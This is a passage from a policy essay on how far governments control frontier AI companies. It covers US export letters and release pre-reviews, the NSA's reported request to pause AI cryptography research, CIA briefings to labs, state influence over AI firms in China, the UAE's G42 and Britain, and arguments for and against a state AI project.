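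From June 12 to July 9, the government in practice licensed the most capable American models. The Commerce Department took one company's models off the market, and the White House limited another's through a request that the company had good reason to treat as an order. The evidence of licensing is weaker after July. The 30-day preview could be close to compulsory for a company whose model officials consider dangerous, even if it is a real choice for others. If VandeHei is right about rejected models, the government continued the licensing in secret.

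Even so, it would be an unusual kind of licensing. An ordinary license applicant knows the standard, gets a decision by a deadline and can appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections when it limited GPT-5.6, and because it had formally agreed to the request, it had no order to challenge in court. The arrangement also lets officials stop a release without having to defend the decision in public.

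In June the Commerce Department and the White House held the power to stop a release, but the NSA could still gain influence over that power without a new law. If the NSA's director finds that a model has passed the secret threshold, the commerce secretary could treat that finding as a reason to issue another export control letter. Executive Order 14409 neither requires nor prevents this, and the company might never see the test results that led to the letter.

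## The request to pause encryption research, and other ties between agencies and companies

In the fall of 2026, the NSA reportedly went beyond reviewing new models and asked AI companies to stop research on breaking encryption, the agency's own specialty.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take impossibly long to solve without the key. Anyone who found a shortcut could read every message that relied on the same problem. If only one agency knew the shortcut, it could read other governments' secrets, but its own government would be in danger if a rival knew it too.

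A shortcut is also harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. The maker of a web browser can fix a bug with an update, but if the mathematics is weak, banks, hospitals and armies have to switch to a different kind of encryption, which can take years. The NSA therefore has strong reasons to care who finds a weakness first and who hears about it.

### From private reports to a public warning

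VandeHei dates the episode to the summer of 2026, when the companies and the government began discussing it in private. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

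The news site The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had kept its AI away from such research, and the Times reported the NSA's request on December 3, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

Between those two stories, on December 2, the NSA called for immediately speeding up the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*.

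The NSA's notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but a second notice, from the NSA and two other federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both notices could be right if the threat is mainly to information that must stay secret for years, since an enemy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Few investors seem to have read the notices that way, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

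On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both were also moving their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

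The White House shared the statement on social media along with one from Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" and reminded the companies that they had promised to act responsibly in the White House accord they signed in September.

### How much is confirmed

The joint statement confirms that the companies took their findings to the government and that officials had a say in the timing of the disclosure. It does not mention a request to pause. The NSA denied on December 8 that it was slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

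Sam Altman came closest to confirming the request, in a podcast released on December 6. He called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue", according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. He said that how such work was done and "who sees what when" were decisions the government "correctly has decided they get to make". Altman runs one of the companies involved, so he should know. But he did not say that the NSA had asked for a pause, and he had reason to sound agreeable about an agency his company has to deal with.

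Everything else about the request comes from unnamed sources, which are among the weaker kinds of evidence. But there are several reports, and not all of them repeat one another. VandeHei described the talks over the summer, and Reuters was the first to report that Google had paused. The reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the four outlets can't be counted as four independent sources. Still, the NSA very probably did make the request, given these reports and the fact that on December 8 it could easily have denied asking but instead denied something broader.

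VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied, but Reuters' two sources said that all three had paused. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google "effectively" stopped in November. Some work may have continued, since according to the joint statement the companies still test models' cryptographic abilities before release. Anthropic also announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption on November 30, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic may have finished that research before the pause, or the pause may not have covered it.

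Nobody has reported what officials said would happen if the companies refused, or when the pause would end. The source of the request is also slightly uncertain, because VandeHei attributes it to "the Trump administration" while the other reports attribute it to the NSA.

### The rules the NSA is considering

Reuters' sources also described a set of draft rules that the NSA had shown to the companies:

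- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

The clearance rule would give the government the most power, because whoever grants clearances decides who may do the work and can remove a researcher by revoking their clearance. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign employees or keep them off the research. One of the sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had become classified. Officials normally require clearances for work a company does for the government, and have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

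The companies have already moved toward the second rule. In their joint statement, they said they were strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A first look at a finding would not by itself give the NSA control over it, but requiring the company to wait for the agency's permission before warning anyone else would.

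Geo News adds that Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. The NSA has no general power to license private research. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, so the NSA would probably need that department's help, a new law, or companies that agreed to the terms by contract. The draft also goes further than the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s.

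There is a reasonable case for the pause. Intelligence officials worried about the companies' security, and nobody can steal a discovery that researchers have not made. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, need until 2027 to replace their encryption, and a hospital or a water company will probably take longer. A practical attack would put every organization that has not switched at risk, so delaying its discovery gives organizations more time to replace their encryption.

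Critics reply that American companies can delay only their own discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese AI was only 90 days behind by some estimates. If both figures are right, the company lost up to two-thirds of its lead in encryption research. However, its models would have kept improving in other ways, and nobody outside China knows how hard Chinese companies are working on codebreaking.

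Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects on different grounds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. He argues that people can trust encryption only if researchers are free to attack it and report what they find, so limits on research would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The events of the fall partly support him, since the government was able to warn people about these weaknesses only because the companies had looked for and found them.

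But Castro's argument works better for weaknesses that are quick to fix. When half the world still uses an encryption method, another discovery may help attackers more than defenders for months or years. A short pause with an end date, together with a fast switch to new encryption, would answer much of his objection, but the reported pause has no known end date.

### What else passes between the agencies and the companies

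The NSA also uses the companies' products. Anthropic's Mythos gives the agency a hacking tool that it apparently did not build itself, and it has reportedly used the tool on both American and foreign networks. Anthropic gets a customer that can judge the tool better than almost anyone and has an interest in keeping the company in business. The joint testing that Anthropic promised in June would also give officials some of the company's expertise, and give the company some idea of what worries them.

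The NSA depends on Anthropic too. That might make officials treat the company well, or it might make them want a guarantee that it could never cut them off. The Pentagon wanted such a guarantee when Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

Help against foreign spies goes mostly from the NSA to the companies. The agency told Axios that it was working with them "to ensure we can collectively defend against that threat", Lotz reported. It knows far more than any company about how foreign services recruit employees and break into networks. But to use that knowledge well, it has to learn a lot about a company, including who works there, where the company keeps its model weights and which projects are worth stealing. The agency could later use this information, gathered for protection, to press the company about a project or an employee.

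The NSA named no company in its statement and gave no example of an attack it had stopped. It described the collaboration as "advancing research that improves national security", which sounds broader than guarding against theft. The phrase could refer to joint work on codebreaking, or only to the testing programs that were already public.

Until December 2026, the CIA had rarely appeared in reports about AI companies. On December 8, the Washington Post reported that the agency had begun sharing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with the leading American developers. One current and two former officials confirmed this, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026), and one of the former officials said the CIA had set up a new unit for the briefings. They cover where China is advancing, where it is struggling and which American technologies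 Chinese spies are targeting.

Two of these officials named xAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients, but the Post could not verify the list or determine how detailed the briefings are. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not respond. The current official said Congress had been notified.

The program is awkward for the CIA because American intelligence agencies have long said that they do not steal foreign companies' secrets to benefit American ones. President Obama banned such collection in 2014, and President Biden's 2022 order on surveillance repeated that giving American companies a commercial advantage was "not a legitimate objective". Because these rules concern the purpose of collection, the CIA could argue that it studies Chinese AI for national security and shares only what the companies need to protect themselves, but it declined to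 explain how the briefings fit Biden's order. There is also a precedent from the Cold War, when the agency stole Soviet weapons plans and passed them to American defense contractors.

Stan (2026) reports in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that China's foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned" and accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets. Washington accuses China's intelligence services of the same thing. But the briefings make it harder for American companies to present themselves to foreign customers as ordinary businesses.

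The benefit to the CIA is less obvious. The companies could tell its analysts whether a Chinese result is impressive or a bluff, though no one has reported that they do. The agency also gains some influence over how the companies see their rivals. Executives who hear in a secret briefing that China is about to overtake them may decide to move faster, and they cannot check the claim or discuss it with outside experts. They could still ignore the agency's advice, so this influence would not amount to control.

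### Cooperation that could become control

Much of the encryption episode looks like ordinary cooperation. The companies took their findings to the government, and the NSA then urged people to abandon the vulnerable encryption. An agency that wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use would have avoided giving that advice, because foreign governments that follow it become harder to spy on. According to VandeHei, all three companies welcomed the warning and the guidance that came with it.

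The companies were also willing to disagree in public. In their joint statement, they cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a fairly plain objection to a pause, but the White House still shared the statement.

The warning is weaker evidence of good intentions than it first appears. The first press report had come out two days earlier, so the secret was already getting out, and the NSA could still use the weakness to read messages it had collected before anyone switched. We also can't infer much about what happened afterward from the companies' decision to approach the government, since a company can volunteer a finding and then lose the power to decide what to do with it.

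Refusing the request would also have been risky. The companies had seen the government take Anthropic's best models off the market in June, after Anthropic turned down an informal request. Anthropic's reported pause began in October, the month it asked an appeals court to reconsider its designation as a supply chain risk, so it was a bad time to quarrel with an agency in the defense department. No one has reported a threat against the company, but officials may not have needed to make one.

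Secrecy makes such pressure hard to resist. According to Reuters' sources, the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, but they could hardly campaign against it while it was secret. Congress and the courts could not examine a request they had not heard about. The public found out from people who talked to reporters, not through any required disclosure. If employees needed clearances, they would risk losing their jobs, and perhaps prosecution, by talking.

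Buying a model, warning a company about spies and briefing it on China all leave the company in charge of what it builds and releases, even if they give an agency more influence. The request to pause encryption research is the best evidence so far that an intelligence agency has wanted a say in what AI companies work on. But it concerned one field, which the NSA has tried to restrict before, and it was not a demand for the final say. The draft rules come much closer to such a demand, because the agency would help decide who could do the research and would see the results first. They are still proposals, and two unnamed people are the only source for them.

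How long the pause lasts may indicate the NSA's motives, since a defensive reason for it should weaken as organizations adopt the new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching by the middle of 2027, but many others will be slower, so the agency could still give a defensive reason for the pause long after that.

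## State control of AI companies in China, the United Arab Emirates and Britain

If every capable state takes control of strategic technology, states other than the United States should be doing so too. China has the strongest AI companies outside the United States, and its government has few legal limits on what it can order them to do. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser chairs the country's main AI company. Britain has a government institute that tests new models but cannot block their release.

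### China's intelligence law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Article 14 lets the intelligence services request this help. Article 16 lets their officers, acting within their authority, enter restricted premises, question people and read or collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. On their face, these articles would let an officer visit an AI company and ask for its users' conversations or a copy of its weights.

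People disagree about how far the law reaches. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quoted in Wikipedia's *National Intelligence Law*, thinks it binds Chinese citizens and companies "regardless of geographic boundaries". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned American firms in a notice (NCSC (2023)) that China's security laws may compel their Chinese employees to help Chinese intelligence. Chinese critics reply that the West has invented the controversy. They can point to Article 8, which requires the intelligence services to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organizations.

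The law is vaguest about what happens to a company that refuses. The authorities may detain or punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but as Lawfare points out, the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. Yahoo was able to challenge its American surveillance order before a judge, although it lost. A Chinese company has no independent court to turn to, so Article 8 probably gives it little protection.

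Even on the broadest reading, the law covers only help with intelligence work. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, could use it to get data and perhaps models from a company, but not to decide what the company trains or releases.

### How Beijing steers its AI companies

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the most direct power over AI releases. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. Much of the assessment concerns censorship. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse to answer at least 95% of a set of questions that the authorities do not want answered.

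Registration does not cover models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad, and it has not stopped companies from publishing weights. Most Chinese labs publish theirs, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), and by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, which Beijing has no way to recall.

The state also buys small shareholdings with special rights. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao. The fund could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two could outvote that director, but managers would have good reason to listen to someone whose colleagues license their products. The stake had more to do with news and video than with AI, and it is not publicly known whether the director has had any say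 over AI models.

Company law also requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organizations. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee has less formal power and mainly tells managers what the party wants and reports to the party on what they are doing.

Chinese officials have gone further in controlling AI staff. In early 2025 they warned leading researchers and executives against visiting the United States, because they feared the travelers might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips. There was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. By May 2026, restrictions that had begun with a few DeepSeek employees were spreading to other private companies and could eventually affect several thousand researchers. TNW's *China extends AI travel curbs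 from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban in practice, with no judicial review. National rules that took effect in September 2026 set out three categories of circumstances in which the government may stop citizens from leaving, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026).

Beijing also has influence over AI companies through money and computing power. Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance reportedly need official approval to accept American capital, and state-funded data centers may not install foreign AI chips, according to *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. The government is pressing state-owned enterprises to build large computing centers. Its current five-year plan provides for leasing out computing power and for monitoring and allocating it nationally.

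The plan also covers managing AI risks over a system's whole life cycle, according to The Cairo Review. Depending on how officials carry out the plan, this could give them influence over training, whereas registration mostly affects finished products.

The Cairo Review calls all this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many tools has little need to seize companies. A takeover might also backfire, because the best engineers could leave and the remaining staff would spend their time reporting to officials. The essay lists several conditions that might change Beijing's mind:

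- An indispensable company resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious accident or political trouble.
- A war or another acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- The United States crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Beijing loses control of the computing power that its companies use.

Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing and direct instructions before any change of ownership.

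The argument is convincing about ownership, but "steering" understates some of these measures. A company that must register a chatbot before launching it, or get permission before sending an engineer to a conference, has lost some control over its releases and staff. Executives also know that the state can punish defiance. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech.

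### Chinese labs and the military

The Cairo Review also says there is "no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved" in China's military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which it says has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

Plenty of evidence indicates that the Chinese military wants the labs' models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draw on thousands of military procurement documents from the past three years, including requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a system for practicing cyberattacks that could work with DeepSeek. In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information and analyze flight paths. Another request mentioned "psychological attack".

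The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens from a six-month period. Reuters had seen that study before publication, so the two findings are not fully independent.

Most of this evidence is about the military and reveals little about the labs. A tender shows what a unit hoped to buy. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so a contractor can install the models without asking either company. The contracts that the Jamestown Foundation lists went to other private firms, such as 100 Trust, a computer hardware company in Shanxi. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, the military and the defense industry have very likely adapted foreign models too, but that does not make the foreign developers military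 contractors.

China's military buys a lot of AI from private companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 338 suppliers of AI-related products and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, though these private suppliers are not necessarily leading labs.

The most direct allegation came from an unnamed State Department official, who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. If true, this would contradict the Cairo Review. The official offered no public proof, and the US government had an interest in making DeepSeek look dangerous. "Little public evidence" would be a fairer summary than "no evidence".

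Open weights also weaken one reason for a takeover. If the Chinese military can download some of the country's best models and hire contractors to adapt them, it does not need to control the companies that made them.

### G42, MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon

G42, an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi, comes closest to having a security chief in charge. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser since 2016. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, he also chairs the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy and a sovereign wealth fund with more than $1 trillion. He can therefore help set the rules for the company he chairs and also fund it.

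It is less clear whether Tahnoon runs an intelligence service. WIRED calls him the UAE's "intelligence chief" in a profile that Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted as *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, but Chatham House gives that title to his brother Hazza and lists Tahnoon only as national security adviser.

According to the public record, Tahnoon deals mainly with strategy and investment. At the end of 2025 he chaired a G42 board meeting that reviewed the company's direction for 2026, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, is on the board. Peng Xiao, the chief executive, manages the company.

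Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024. In September 2025 he led a board meeting on its OpenAI and Altera deals, as Khan (2025) reported in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*. MGX co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). These investments give Abu Dhabi a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no public sign that they let Tahnoon decide what either company builds or releases.

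He probably makes the final decision on G42's biggest deals. It is unknown whether he decides what its models may do or has ever overruled its managers on a technical question, and unclear how much data G42 shares with Emirati intelligence. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government used ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, for spying. The app's makers denied this.

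Even the ownership is hard to establish. Shqipmedia's *Princi, spiunazhi dhe AI-ja* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian investigation, describes a complicated boundary between Tahnoon's own wealth, the ruling family's and the state's. Many people who work with him have signed confidentiality agreements.

Foreign officials have shaped G42 too. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the company could be trusted with American technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. American officials worried about its business with Chinese companies. Gannon investigated the company and then began telling the Emiratis what Washington wanted. G42 replaced its Chinese equipment and accepted security requirements. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion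 in it under a binding security agreement.

An American intelligence agency helped to change how G42 worked, but its influence depended on a civilian department, the Commerce Department, which controls exports of the advanced American chips G42 needed. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official, toured G42's headquarters himself before he was satisfied. In 2025 the Trump administration pledged about 500,000 advanced chips a year to the UAE, with roughly a fifth for G42. The US government can still cut off that supply, even if Tahnoon controls the company's strategy.

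Security may not have been the only consideration. Shortly before Trump took office, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. The institute tests companies' models by agreement with them, sometimes before release. It tells the companies what it finds, and they decide how to respond.

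In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not given the institute access to models before release, months after agreeing to such testing at a summit in Britain. The British government did not punish them. OpenAI had much more to fear from turning down the White House in June 2026.

The institute has close ties to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute. Both are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced by the government in November 2024, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. GCHQ therefore probably learns a good deal about new models. How much it learns before a launch, and whether its own staff handle unreleased models, is not publicly known. No public report describes GCHQ asking a company to delay a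 model's release.

The British government can be forceful when it wants data. In early 2025 it reportedly issued a secret order for access to Apple customers' encrypted backups. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. Companies can often withdraw a feature from a market of Britain's size without much harm to their business, which limits how much the government can demand.

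### Who decides in each country

Britain has the least control of the three states, mainly visibility into what AI companies are doing. China makes its permission to companies conditional and has partly integrated their operations with the state's. The UAE comes closest to owning its AI companies.

| Decision | China | UAE (G42) | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Companies, though the state influences their supply of computing power | G42's leaders, within American limits on chips | Companies |
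| Release | The internet regulator, for many public services in China | Probably the board for major decisions, but details are unknown | Companies |
| Use | Companies, under state censorship rules | Unknown | Companies, within ordinary law |
| Staff | Companies hire, but officials restrict travel | Tahnoon's board oversees the managers | Companies |
| Model weights | Companies, which often publish them | Unknown | Companies |
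| Known role of intelligence services | A legal right to request help and files | Unclear, though the national security adviser is chairman | Technical cooperation with the testing institute |

China's leading AI labs are still largely private, even though its government is capable, treats AI as strategically important and could take over a company with few legal obstacles. This makes China the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects states to nationalize frontier AI.

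A weaker premise, that capable states will want some control over their AI companies, fits China much better. But China's motives differ from those assumed in the argument that AI is a weapon. Beijing began registering chatbots in 2023 mainly to control what they told the public, and it already censored search engines and social media, which aren't weapons. The travel restrictions are better evidence that strategic value leads to state control, because they single out AI researchers, and officials have linked the restrictions to fears about secrets.

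Tahnoon was involved in G42 almost from the start, and the company grew with the ruling family's money, so it isn't an example of a state seizing a private company because its technology had become too important. A country that wants an AI industry but has few private investors able to pay for one may end up with state control whether or not it regards AI as a weapon.

Britain has left release decisions to companies, but it is a weak counterexample. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, and so are the other companies whose models the institute most needs to test. If a British minister tried to take over DeepMind, Britain would gain little beyond some offices, because Google could keep the weights on computers abroad, and the attempt would cause a dispute with Washington.

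## Whether governments would develop AI more safely and competently than companies

A government could control its AI companies and still handle the technology badly. Supporters of a state project say it could end the race between companies, prevent model theft and keep dangerous methods secret. Opponents doubt that officials could build frontier models at all.

### Racing at home and abroad

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A company that fears being overtaken has a reason to cut its safety work short. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make AI's risks more acute. A single state project would have no American competitor to overtake it if its director ordered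 a pause.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024 and calls it a rough research note. It argues that merging the companies into one project might reduce domestic racing less than people expect. Teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could slow separate companies down by regulating them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

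Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little gain in other companies copying them.

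The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Forethought points out that a country with a long lead can afford to slow down later, so speeding up American work might eventually reduce racing. In a hypothetical case, American companies are 12 months from a dangerous level of ability and Chinese companies are 18 months away. If a single project pools America's chips and gets there in 9 months, the American lead grows from 6 months to 9. But if China responds by pooling its own chips and gets there in 14 months, the lead shrinks to 5 months, and both countries reach the dangerous level sooner. The American project might also be slower than the companies, because of bureaucracy or because it tries fewer ideas.

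A long lead helps only if the project uses it to slow down, and Forethought thinks this would be politically hard for a project meant to beat China. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began because scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, good evidence showed that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The work continued after Germany surrendered, although the United States was still at war with Japan.

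An article in Lawfare questions whether the race between states has a finish line. It argues that a small American advantage is useful, but that officials should still weigh costs and benefits as they would for any other technology. Governments could also try to avoid the race by building AGI together, an option Forethought explored in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

The race between domestic companies is a good argument for rules that bind all of them, since companies would not fear being overtaken at home if a regulator could make every one of them pause. State ownership would have an advantage over such rules only if officials could not enforce them. That could happen if, for example, officials could not tell what companies were training, and Forethought concedes that good regulation is hard in such a young field.

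### Security and the agencies' stolen tools

A government can investigate the people it hires, keep computers off the internet and use its own spies to learn what foreign spies are planning. Forethought also expects a single project to have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But a single project that held the best American models would attract more serious attacks, and earlier. It might also need so many people and buildings that thieves would have more ways in than they do with several smaller companies. Forethought concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target. It would probably stop criminals and weaker states more reliably than China.

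Intelligence agencies have lost some of their most dangerous secrets. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the NSA. The most damaging, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Many organizations had not installed the fix. In May, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack. A former White House official estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. No one has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

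In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing files about the CIA's hacking tools and methods under the name Vault 7, and in 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking them. An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the files had gone quietly to a foreign government. The review estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which is within that range.

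Neither case shows that a company would have done better against the same thieves, and outsiders can't count the thefts the agencies prevented. But both agencies suffered thefts despite having guarded buildings and staff with clearances, so transferring model weights to the government would not by itself make them safe. Some of the CIA's mistakes were also ordinary, and a private company could avoid them if the law required it and the NSA helped.

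The security argument therefore supports compulsory standards more than state ownership. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though they say they are not experts on this. The argument for ownership would be much stronger if a state facility were the only way to keep out Chinese intelligence.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

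Some discoveries are dangerous to publish, such as a practical attack on the encryption that banks use. A company can sue employees who break confidentiality agreements, but a government can classify the work and imprison people who leak it, which is a stronger deterrent.

Classification also shuts out people who might find mistakes. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led the government to take Fable 5 off the market. If the model had been developed in a classified project, they would probably never have seen it.

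A government can also use secrecy to hide accidents. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform points out that the Atomic Energy Commission tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it. In a worse case, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

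Supporters of a state project can point to the US Navy, which has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955, under heavy secrecy, without a known meltdown. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for decades, interviewed its officers himself and had his engineers check contractors' work closely. The two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, also review each other's designs. A secret program can have competent critics if they have clearances and enough independence to object.

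Companies also keep secrets. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. The public learned this only because employees talked to a reporter. They risked losing their jobs, and could have gone to prison if the project had been classified.

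On balance, the danger of publishing certain methods justifies classifying those methods, but not a whole field of research. A law could still require companies to report accidents, which would give outsiders information they now get mainly from leaks.

### Whether the state could do the work

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2026 column for The Free Press that nationalization would hand the lead in AI to America's competitors. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more powerful, that the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record with large, advanced software projects.

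The NSA reportedly spent more than $1 billion on Trailblazer, a system for sorting through intercepted communications, before abandoning it in 2006. Cowen's point about China is weaker, because the Chinese government left frontier models to companies that were already good at building them, rather than trying to build one in a government laboratory and failing.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that markets help people discover which products and methods work. Under nationalization, officials would have to decide in advance which companies and technical approaches to support. Thierer notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, so officials would probably not have picked them. He objects to government shareholdings as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes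 and general regulations. But a government that held shares without votes would not have to choose any technical approach, so his argument about officials picking approaches applies mainly to ownership that comes with control.

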